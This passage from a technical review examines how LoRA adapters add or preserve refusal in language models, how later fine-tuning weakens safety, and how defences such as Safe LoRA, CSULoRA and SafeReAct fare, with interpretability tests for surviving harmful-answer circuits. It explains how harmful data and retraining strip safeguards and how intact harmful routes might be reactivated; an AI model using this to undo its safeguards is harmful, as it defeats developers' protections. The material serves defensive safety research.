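The stable rank of a weight change is 1 if a single direction dominates and equals the ordinary rank if all directions are equally strong. Full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model produced a change with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Refusal seems to need only a few directions, so the researchers conjectured that most of the change was unnecessary and interfered with reasoning.

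When Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the adapter's rank from 1 to 64, reasoning declined as rank increased, although very little between 1 and 8. Safety fell noticeably between rank 4 and rank 64, but full fine-tuning was safer than rank 64. They suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to train. They kept α at 16, so the scaling α/r fell from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64, which may have contributed.

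They support the explanation with a mathematical model in which a single matrix performs an old task and a new one. The two tasks use input directions at right angles to each other, but the inputs for each task also contain a little noise in the remaining directions. The weights for the old task turn this noise into small errors on the new task, so full fine-tuning removes those weights completely if it continues until the loss stops falling.

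An adapter of rank r cannot do this. If the new task needs rank r_new, the adapter spends that much on learning it and uses only the surplus, Δ = r − r_new, to delete the strongest directions of the old task. Apart from terms that vanish as the noise shrinks, and provided the new task's directions are strong enough relative to the noise,

loss on the old task ≤ CΔ/d

where d is the stable rank of the old task's weights and C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. If a rank-4 adapter learns a rank-1 task and the old task has a stable rank of 100, the old task loses at most 3 percent of C. If the old task's stable rank is only 1.2, the limit is above C and offers no protection.

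By this argument, the adapter preserves any old ability that is spread over many directions, not only reasoning. Writing a detailed harmful answer is probably such an ability, because it draws on grammar and general knowledge. If Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is right, LoRA should protect the harmful route for the same reason that it protects mathematics. However, the model exaggerates the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, because real training stops long before it has removed everything that contributes a little noise. The old skills in the letter-counting and box-tracking models also survived full fine-tuning.

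The theory also predicts that LoRA will work less well when the ability it must preserve is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-trained model without reasoning training, and found that LoRA no longer gave a good balance of safety and usefulness. But Mou and colleagues got good results with three larger models that also lacked reasoning training. Model size or the choice of tests may explain the failure better than the dimension of the ability.

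Both groups suggest that adapters do little damage because their updates are nearly at right angles to the original weights. As in Jain and colleagues' small model, chance alone could produce much of this separation. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also removed the part of the update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights, on both the input and the output side. Safety fell, and they had to enlarge the rest of the update to restore it, so the adapter had relied partly on directions that the original model uses heavily. Reasoning improved slightly on some tests and not on others.

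### Refusal hidden by reasoning training

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning training hides a model's refusal mechanism without removing it. One reason is that a prompt can bring back some refusals. In the Llama-based R1 model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt with examples of refusals lowered the rate of harmful answers from 33 to 17 percent on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 88 to 77 percent, which suggests that reasoning and refusal compete.

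To test this, the researchers pruned weights that matter for reasoning. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its input, and selected the top 40 percent on reasoning problems. They excluded any weight that was also in the top 30 percent on safety data, then set the remaining selected weights to zero. Harmful answers fell sharply in both models tested, while pruning a random 20 percent of the weights had no effect. In the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang (2025), one of the researchers, concluded that this training masks safety rather than erasing it.

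The random control is not a close match for the targeted pruning because it removed some of the weights that scored highly on safety data, while the targeted pruning spared them all. A better control would spare the same safety weights and remove others that matter for some unrelated skill. Pruning may also have made the models unable to write a useful harmful answer, and the judge would count an incoherent answer as safe. Li and colleagues do not report how often the pruned models refused or how well they could still write. They also chose the pruning thresholds based on results from JailbreakBench, one of the two sets they used to show the effect.

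The origin of the hidden mechanism is also uncertain. Li and colleagues note that the R1 models did not start from aligned models. If reasoning training hid a refusal mechanism that they already had, it was presumably the weak one that many base models have. Comparing the pruned models with their base models would help settle this.

Li and colleagues then trained adapters to bring refusal back, a method they call SafeReAct. The adapted model learns to imitate, on harmful requests, the internal activity of its own pruned version. The training loss at step t of T is

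L = c(1 − t/2T)·L_align + c(t/2T)·L_retain

L_align is the distance between the two models' activity on harmful requests, and L_retain is the distance between the adapted model's activity and the original's on reasoning problems. The constant c sets the overall strength. Training starts with all the weight on L_align and ends with equal weight on both terms. The method needs harmful requests but no written refusals. Li and colleagues matched the activity at every fifth layer and trained rank-16 adapters for 300 steps.

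The table compares SafeReAct with circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful text, and SafeChain, which trains on 50,000 safe answers with written reasoning. All three methods used LoRA. The first two rows for each model give the percentage of harmful answers, and the third gives accuracy.

| Model | Test | Before | Circuit breaking | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
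| R1, Llama 8B | JailbreakBench | 33 | 2 | 27 | 0 |
| | XSTest | 8 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| | GSM8K | 88 | 85 | 63 | 87 |
| R1, Qwen 7B | JailbreakBench | 45 | 47 | 8 | 1 |
| | XSTest | 27 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| | GSM8K | 92 | 92 | 71 | 91 |
| OpenThinker-7B | JailbreakBench | 43 | 41 | 9 | 0 |
| | XSTest | 19 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| | GSM8K | 93 | 85 | 79 | 91 |
| R1, Qwen 14B | JailbreakBench | 23 | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| | XSTest | 8 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
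| | GSM8K | 94 | 86 | 81 | 94 |

SafeReAct nearly eliminated harmful answers on JailbreakBench and kept almost all of the models' accuracy. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose by at most about 2 points. The method also worked on two 32-billion-parameter models and on models trained for medicine and finance. In the medical model, harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 66 to 6 percent, and accuracy on medical questions fell from 77 to 74 percent. All of these results come from single runs without error bars. XSTest is the fairest test of safety here because it was not used to choose the pruning thresholds. Harmful answers fell on XSTest too, in all four reasoning models.

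LoRA does not always protect reasoning. SafeChain's adapters had the same rank as SafeReAct's, but accuracy on GSM8K fell by 13 to 25 points. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapters were trained on short refusals, while SafeChain's were trained on 50,000 long answers in a different style, so the training data evidently matter as well as the rank. *R1-Act* (2025) also reports large gains in safety with little loss of reasoning after training on only 1,000 examples.

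SafeReAct's success does not prove that its adapters uncovered a hidden mechanism. The adapters were trained to imitate a pruned model's activity on harmful requests, and each request given to the pruned model ended with a reminder not to write anything harmful or misleading. The adapters may have learned to behave as if that reminder were always present. Li and colleagues do not report training adapters to imitate the unpruned model with the same reminder, which would show how much the pruning contributed.

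### The harmful route after training

None of these groups tested whether the adapted models could still carry out the computation behind a harmful answer. Yu and colleagues' confined adapter leaves all the weights outside the circuit as they were in the base model. Removing the circuit from the base model had raised attack success to 91 percent, so the remaining weights were able to produce harmful answers. Removing the same units from the adapted Llama model would also remove the adapter's whole direct contribution, leaving exactly the network from that earlier test. The adapted model's weights therefore certainly still store the ability. Probes or activation patching would be needed to find out how much of that computation stays active while the adapter is making the model refuse.

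The safety scores cannot settle this either, because they come from fixed lists of requests, whereas an adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and keeps changing the request until one works. Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks from their study, and Yu, Li and their colleagues did not test attacks designed against their adapters. WildJailbreak, which Mou and colleagues used, contains jailbreaks unlike the training data, but nobody wrote them to target these adapters. A model could therefore have an attack success rate of zero on such a list and still have an intact harmful route that the listed requests do not reach.

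The groups that studied reasoning models did not test whether their safe versions stay safe when trained further for a new purpose. Li and colleagues' account gives a reason to test this. If ordinary reasoning training can hide a refusal mechanism that 300 steps of training with an adapter bring back, then the adapter may also have only hidden the route to a harmful answer, and more ordinary training could uncover it.

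## What further training does to safety behaviour

Developers often take a model that refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it again for another purpose. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that this can weaken refusal even if the new data are harmless (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). According to *Safe LoRA* (2024), the effect occurs in both closed and open models, and with LoRA as well as full fine-tuning.

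More recent measurements suggest that the effect of harmless data is often small and varies from case to case. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four chat models on five harmless datasets. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the models 1,840 harmful requests, and a second model judged the answers. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes, then less common. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before training and, for four of the datasets, in the version that did best on the new task.

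| Model | Before | Mathematics | Science | Yes-or-no questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

The two highest figures are misleading because, after training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these answers unsafe. Among the other results, the largest increase was in the smallest model, but Qwen3-4B became much safer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase after mathematics training is about 33 requests out of 1,840. That model became safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on one of the two BeaverTails sets.

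Harmful data weaken safety much more than harmless data do. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, also found that harmless data did not consistently weaken safety, so they added a small share of unsafe examples. Attack success then rose from 2.7 to 60.6 percent in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 2.5 to 48.9 percent in Gemma-3-4B-it.

### Three explanations

Safety behaviour may be fragile because it depends on a small part of the network. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei et al., 2024) located it in about 3 percent of the parameters. Training for another purpose could accidentally disturb those parameters.

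In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) looked for the damage in the internal activity of Llama-2-7B-Chat. At each layer of the original model, they trained a linear probe to tell harmful requests with safe responses from harmless ones. When they applied the same probes after fine-tuning the model with LoRA, accuracy fell by more than 10 points at every layer. They concluded that the activity that normally triggers refusal had changed too much to trigger it.

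The old probes could also have failed because training shifted all of the model's activity, which would be less worrying because new probes might still separate the two groups. Refitting the probes would show whether the information had disappeared or only moved. Testing a probe for an unrelated property would show whether training affects safety more than other properties.

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why harmless data could have this effect. Let W_S be the part of a weight matrix that responds most to harmful requests, X the activity on harmless training data, and G the gradient for the weight update. If ‖W_S X‖ > γ, then

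‖W_S Gᵀ‖ > γσ_min

where σ_min is the smallest singular value of the gradient at the layer's output. In other words, if harmless data activate the safety-related part, training on them also pushes on it. But the guarantee is weak when σ_min is close to zero, as it is when the gradient is concentrated in a few directions.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, base their explanation on the amount of data. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because probable text needs a shorter code. They therefore treat training as compressing several datasets together with limited capacity, so that larger datasets have more influence. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller dataset used for later fine-tuning. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, their theorem states that

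dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

The symbol Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, a little further training should damage the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this "elasticity" and compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further.

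The theorem assumes that each dataset follows a power-law distribution, which the paper lists as its main theoretical limitation. It also assumes that the model learned all the data together. In practice, alignment comes after pretraining, and networks that learn tasks one after another tend to forget the earlier ones.

Their first test used three copies of a model saved at successive points during fine-tuning. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier copy on the later one's answers. This held in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two losses come from different texts, so the result would be the same without any pull towards pretraining if the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

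In the second test, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety declined faster and ended up lower. The early decline was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data. A model that starts out safer has further to fall, which could explain the faster decline but not the worse final result.

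Unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so this test cannot distinguish a return to pretraining from ordinary learning. Harmless data are more informative. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety often recovered as training on harmless data continued, through a mechanism they say is not yet clear. None of the three explanations predicts this recovery. Elasticity is still influential, however, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses it as a theoretical basis for the fragility of alignment.

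### Restricting a later adapter

If safety depends on particular directions in the weights, a developer could try to keep later training from disturbing them. *Safe LoRA* does this by correcting an adapter after training, using only the weights of the aligned model and its base model. For each adapted matrix, it takes four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get V = W_aligned − W_base.
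2. Build the matrix Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which projects onto the output directions of V.
3. Multiply the new adapter's update ΔW by Ĉ and compute the cosine between ĈΔW and ΔW.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise, leave ΔW alone.

For example, suppose an update writes (3, 4) to a layer with two outputs, while V writes only to the first output. The projection gives (3, 0), and its cosine with the original update is 0.6. With τ = 0.7 the method removes the 4, and with τ = 0.5 it changes nothing.

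The method treats updates within V's directions as unlikely to harm safety. But the update −V, which turns the aligned model back into the base model, lies entirely within those directions. Its cosine is 1, so the method would leave it unchanged.

The exact formula also does nothing if V is square and has full rank, because Ĉ is then the identity matrix. The paper's example code uses a faster version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, which gives more weight to V's strongest directions. After training on purely harmful data, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.055 out of 5 for harmfulness with the faster version and 1.18 with the exact one, where the lowest possible score is 1.

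Vishnubhotla and colleagues got mixed results when they tested Safe LoRA on harmless data. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers from 6.9 to 3.2 percent, while accuracy fell only from 68.5 to 67.8 percent. For Qwen3-8B trained on science, harmful answers rose from 5.7 to 9.7 percent and accuracy fell from 77.7 to 75.9 percent. These figures are for the most accurate version under each method.

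### The case against a separate safety region

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested the assumption behind such defences in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They used five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model they computed V twice, from the official aligned version and from a base model they had trained on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, harmful answers, or a mixture of both, and split each update into the part within V's strongest directions and the rest.

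Harmful and mathematical updates had about the same share of their squared size within V's directions, and no more than within random directions. If V's directions were specific to safety, harmful updates should depend on them more than mathematical ones do. V's directions did affect behaviour more than random ones, since keeping only the part of an update within them preserved more of both the mathematical improvement and the harm.

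The mixed-data results come closest to testing Safe LoRA's assumption. The table compares keeping the part of the update in the strongest half of V's directions with keeping the part in half of a random set of directions. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Measure | Aligned model | V's strongest half | Random half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 47% | 55% | 52% | 60% |
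| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.68 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 61% | 65% | 64% | 73% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 74% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.96 |

In all three models, keeping V's directions left the model slightly more harmful than keeping random ones, the opposite of what Safe LoRA needs. The paper's text describes these figures as the effect of removing directions, but the caption and the numbers fit keeping them. The difference is only 0.12 each time, so the table is better evidence that V's directions offer no special protection than that they are harmful.

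Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates directly, using

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the main directions of the two updates, k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of those directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if one set of directions contains the other and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. In the official aligned models, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematical one. In the models that the researchers had trained for safety themselves, the alignment update and the mathematical one overlapped most. If there were a separate safety region, the largest overlap should be between the alignment and harmful updates, since both change safety.

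This is strong evidence that preserving a few main directions of the weights would not protect safety. Safety may still depend on a scattered set of weights, such as the 3 percent that Wei and colleagues identified.

### Whether the objection applies to CSULoRA

CSULoRA also relies on V, but it shrinks parts of an update instead of removing them. It takes the input and output directions that account for 95 percent of V's squared strength, then splits ΔW into four parts according to whether each part lies within the input directions, the output directions, both or neither. It keeps the part within both and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), where

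λ = E / (E_both + 0.05E_total)

E is the squared size of the part, E_both is the squared size of the part that lies within both sets of directions, and E_total is the squared size of the whole update. If E_both is 20 percent of E_total and one other part makes up the remaining 80 percent, λ is 3.2 and that other part shrinks to 24 percent of its original strength. No part can shrink below about 5 percent of its original strength.

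Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on the adapters they had trained with some unsafe examples. The table gives accuracy at following detailed instructions, which the training was meant to improve, and attack success on harmful requests.

| Model | Measure | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Following instructions | 73.6% | 83.0% | 80.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |
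| | Attack success | 2.7% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 40.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Following instructions | 76.5% | 84.4% | 85.1% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| | Attack success | 2.5% | 48.9% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 1.4% |

SaLoRA, which Li and colleagues built on their probe results, forces the adapter's output to be at right angles to the model's main activity on about 300 harmful requests. It gave little protection here. With the same threshold, Safe LoRA worked well in Gemma but not at all in Llama, so its success seems to depend heavily on the model and settings.

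CSULoRA made both models slightly safer than they were before fine-tuning. It preserved most of the improvement in following instructions for Llama and all of it for Gemma. These results come from one random seed, and the test counted any answer without a recognisable refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it was harmless.

Ponkshe and colleagues' objection applies more to the explanation for this success than to the success itself. If useful and harmful training were inseparable, cutting attack success in Gemma from 49 to 1 percent should have removed most of the useful gain. But this does not show that V identifies what is safe. Most of the training examples were harmless, so the harmful behaviour may depend on a weaker part of the update, which disappears first when the update shrinks. Shrinking the whole adapter evenly, or replacing V's directions with random ones, would test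 this. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that V may mix safety with other learning, and cite an earlier version of Ponkshe and colleagues' study.

Another defence prevents the later adapter from changing the model's response to harmful requests. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, record the model's activations on a sample of harmful requests and build a matrix P that maps those activations to zero. The adapter computes BAPx instead of BAx, so it adds nothing for those requests and the model should refuse them as before. For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on mathematics, the rate of harmful answers was 3.6 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for the best previous method, and accuracy was slightly higher. The adapter is guaranteed to add exactly nothing only for the sampled requests. A larger sample extends the guarantee to more requests but leaves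 fewer directions in which the adapter can learn the new task.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the base model

All of these defences leave the ability to give a harmful answer in the model. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to stop the model from learning the necessary knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' study of biological threats, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8 percent of pretraining documents, with no measurable loss of general ability.

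This was still a modest amount of retraining, at about 17 hours per run on two processors. The researchers argue that good training data would be harder to obtain than computing time. They tested models without instruction training on factual questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, so the results don't show how a full assistant would behave. The filtered models could also use the missing information when the prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training when the prompt also supplied the information.

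Filtering pretraining data may also do little to reduce a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist later fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance. Writing a threatening letter requires no rare knowledge, so a developer would still need to train the model to refuse.

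More precise filtering has a larger effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also withstood retraining about ten times as well as a leading unlearning method, and refusal training generalised better in the filtered models than in an unfiltered one.

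Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents. At about 1 billion parameters, the model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Two million tokens is still very little data, but the advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, with little change in performance on general text.

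### Safety that came from an adapter

Almost none of these results concern safety that an adapter added. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and the tests of Safe LoRA, CSULoRA and Zhang and colleagues' method all started from official chat models and used adapters for the later task. Ponkshe and colleagues safety-trained base models themselves, but they studied directions in the weights, not whether adapters make safety more or less durable.

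The exception is the circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' study, which used LoRA adapters and failed after further training on Wikipedia articles. Safety from an adapter can therefore be fragile even when the new data are unrelated to the suppressed subject. But these adapters did not teach the model to refuse, so a refusal adapter might hold up better or worse.

Defences based on V, the weight change from safety training, would also work differently with a safety adapter. If a rank-16 adapter is the model's only safety training, V is the adapter's correction and has at most 16 output directions. In a matrix with 4,096 outputs, a later update in a random direction would have a cosine of only about 0.06 with its projection onto those directions. At a threshold of 0.5, the exact version of Safe LoRA would replace the update with that projection. This would remove more than 99 percent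 of the update's squared size, probably including most of the new skill.

A developer can also merge the safety adapter into the base model's weights before further training, or keep it separate and frozen while a second adapter learns the new task. If the adapter is merged, later full fine-tuning can change the safety weights. Freezing protects those weights, but the second adapter can still alter the activations that reach the first, including the signal that triggers refusal. None of these studies compares the two arrangements.

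## How to test one safety adapter

Where refusal is located and how much of the old computation stays active both vary with the base model and the training method, so a developer cannot infer how one safety adapter works from experiments on others. The claim that "the old circuit survives" under an adapter could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Main test | Result that would refute it |
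|---|---|---|
| The adapter uses the base model's refusal circuit | With the adapter on, replace that circuit's activity with its activity on a harmless request | The model still refuses, and no other components have compensated |
| The circuit for the harmful answer is intact | Copy its activity from the adapted model into the base model | The base model stops answering |
| That circuit can still decide the output | With the adapter on, copy in its activity from the base model | The adapted model still refuses |

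Here, a circuit is "intact" if it still performs its original function while the adapter is on. Freezing preserves the weights but doesn't guarantee this. In the toy layer, the route to an answer stays intact under the adapter that adds 3h to the refusal score, but not under the one that subtracts 2t from the comply score. Because results may depend on how a request is worded, the developer should run each test separately on plainly worded requests, disguised requests and any requests that get past the adapter.

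### Turning the adapter down

A developer can weaken an adapter without retraining it by adding a factor λ between 0 and 1:

W = W₀ + λ(α/r)BA

Scaling the adapter's weight update by λ gives the base model at λ = 0 and the adapted model at λ = 1. Values in between show how far the adapter can be weakened before the model stops refusing. If the model complies with most harmful requests at λ = 0.9, the full adapter is only just strong enough to overcome the base model's tendency to comply.

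The refusal rate is a poor measure for this test because it can jump while the model changes smoothly. A better measure is the score of the most likely complying token minus that of the most likely refusing token. If this difference falls steadily from 4 to −2 as the adapter's strength λ rises from 0 to 1, the model switches from answering to refusing at λ = 0.67, even though nothing inside it changes abruptly at that point. The test also needs harmless requests and ordinary text as controls, because a half-strength adapter may simply make the model worse.

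A developer can't tell how the adapter works from the output alone. On the plainly harmful request (1, 1), the toy model begins to refuse at λ = 0.5 with one adapter and at λ = 0.75 with the other, and the two curves look much alike. The comply score distinguishes the adapters, because it stays at 2 with the first and falls to 0 with the second. A developer should therefore record both the answers and the activity of the suspected circuits at each value of λ.

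Giving each layer its own λ shows where the adapter acts, but switching off one layer at a time can miss layers that matter. Suppose the adapters in layers 10 and 20 each add 3 to a refusal score of 0.5, and the comply score is 2. With either adapter off, the refusal score is still 3.5, so the model refuses. With both off, the score drops to 0.5 and the model answers. Testing pairs or blocks of layers would reveal this effect, as would switching on one layer at a time.

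Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven open model families, layers tend to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The cancellation grows with the strength of the earlier layer's output. Turning down the adapter in layer 10 may therefore also weaken the correction in layer 11, in which case the change in the final score understates what layer 10 contributed.

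### Whether refusal runs through the old circuit

The developer first has to find the base model's refusal circuit, using requests kept out of the later test. Then, with the adapter on, the developer gives the model new harmful requests and replaces the circuit's activity with its activity on matching harmless requests. If the model stops refusing, and replacing the activity of the same number of random components does not have this effect, the adapted model's refusals depend on the circuit.

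That result is ambiguous if the adapter writes into the circuit's own units, because the replacement then also removes the adapter's contribution. The layer's output is the sum of W₀x from the base model and BAx from the adapter, so the developer can separate the two by replacing W₀x in those units and leaving BAx unchanged. If the model still refuses, the adapter acts through those units but does not need what the base model computed there.

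It is weaker evidence to search for a refusal circuit before and after training and compare the two lists of components. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search on one unchanged model, the circuits overlapped by only 26 percent, so a low overlap between two models may come from the search itself. The developer should search each model several times and check whether the circuits differ more between the two models than between searches of the same model. Even identical lists would not show that the components do the same job. Prakash and colleagues avoided this problem by running the old circuit alone in the new model.

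### Whether the harmful circuit still does its work

To test whether the circuit for a harmful answer is intact, the developer runs the base model and the adapted model on the same text and copies the circuit's activity from the adapted model into the base model. If the base model still answers, the circuit's output in the adapted model is still good enough to produce the answer. The test needs a control that uses activity from an unrelated request instead. If the base model answers even then, the circuit was never necessary for the answer, and the test can't show whether it is intact.

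Linear probes can supply a second kind of evidence by testing whether the adapted model's activations contain a detail of the answer that does not appear in the request. High accuracy means little by itself, because a probe might instead learn to associate words in the request with the right labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on a task it can solve only by memorising. In their main example, the real task was to label each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural-network probe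 scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task may therefore reflect its greater ability to memorise.

A good control rules out the shortcut in the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states would help a model when patched in. States from early in the chain of thought helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen-2.5-7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In a safety test, topic is the likely shortcut, so the developer could shuffle the control's labels among requests on the same topic.

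The developer should train the probe with the adapter off and test it with the adapter on. If the probe fails, the developer should refit it with the adapter still on. If the refitted probe does no better than its control, the adapted model no longer holds the information in a form that a linear probe can read. If either probe succeeds, the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that this does not show that the model uses it.

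### A hypothetical example

Suppose a developer tests one harmful request that the base model answers and the adapted model refuses. All the numbers in this example are invented. The score is again that of the likeliest complying token minus that of the likeliest refusing token, so a positive score means that the model begins to answer. Recovery expresses each result as a fraction of the distance between the two unpatched runs:

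recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

By convention, the "clean" run shows the behaviour under study and the "corrupted" run lacks it. Here the behaviour is the harmful answer, so the base model's run is the clean one.

| Run | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (clean) | 4.0 | 1 |
| Adapted model (corrupted) | −2.0 | 0 |
| Adapted model, harmful circuit's activity copied from the base model | 2.5 | 0.75 |
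| Adapted model, random components' activity copied from the base model | −1.7 | 0.05 |
| Base model, harmful circuit's activity copied from the adapted model | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The main result is (2.5 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.5/6 = 0.75, so restoring the circuit's old activity on this request moves the score three quarters of the way back to the base model's. The patched score of 2.5 is positive, so the model also begins to answer. The circuit can therefore still determine the first token while the adapter is on, and the result for random components suggests that patching in general doesn't have this effect.

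The same result is also evidence that the circuit is not intact, because copying in the base model's activity can change the score only if the adapter had altered that activity. The last row confirms this, because the adapted model's version of the circuit no longer makes the base model answer. The adapter seems to work by silencing the circuit, but later layers would still respond to the circuit if something switched it back on. If the recovery had been near zero, the circuit might have been fully active but outweighed, as in the toy layer with 3h added.

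A recovery of 0.75 means that patching closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores. It doesn't mean that three quarters of the circuit survives or that three quarters of harmful requests would get through. Nor must the remaining quarter of the effect lie elsewhere, because two circuits that can each produce the answer might both score 0.75. The model may also still refuse at this recovery. For example, if the clean score is 1.0 and the corrupted score is −4.0, the patched score is −0.25, and the model refuses. If the clean and corrupted scores are close together, a little noise can produce almost any recovery.

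Because the developer inserted the activity, the example also doesn't show whether any real request would produce it. The best test cases are requests that get past the adapter without intervention. For each one, the developer can replace the harmful circuit's activity with its activity from a refused version of the request. If the harmful answer stops, the circuit was causing it in the ordinary run. If the answer continues, the model has another way to produce it. Longer answers also need checking, because a model can begin to comply and refuse a sentence later.

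### What relearning speed can add

A frozen base model certainly still stores the skill, so fast relearning shows only how easily further training lets the old circuit determine the output again. The right baseline for relearning speed is a model that never had the skill, like the models that had never seen a story with a twist.

Nobody can remove one skill from the pretraining of a finished model, but a developer could add a harmless one, such as knowledge of an invented country. The developer would teach one copy of the base model facts about the country and leave a second copy untaught. Each copy would then get an adapter trained to refuse questions about the country, followed by the same retraining to answer them. If the taught copy learns to answer no faster than the untaught one, its old knowledge gives it no advantage under the adapter. If it learns faster, ablating the circuit that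 originally produced the answers would show whether that circuit is responsible.

The result might not carry over to real harmful requests, because a few invented facts are much narrower than abilities learned throughout pretraining.

### When other components compensate

Ablating a circuit may have little effect because other parts of the network compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual statements. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's top-ranked word.

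Disabling an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together offset about 70 percent of the resulting drop in that score.

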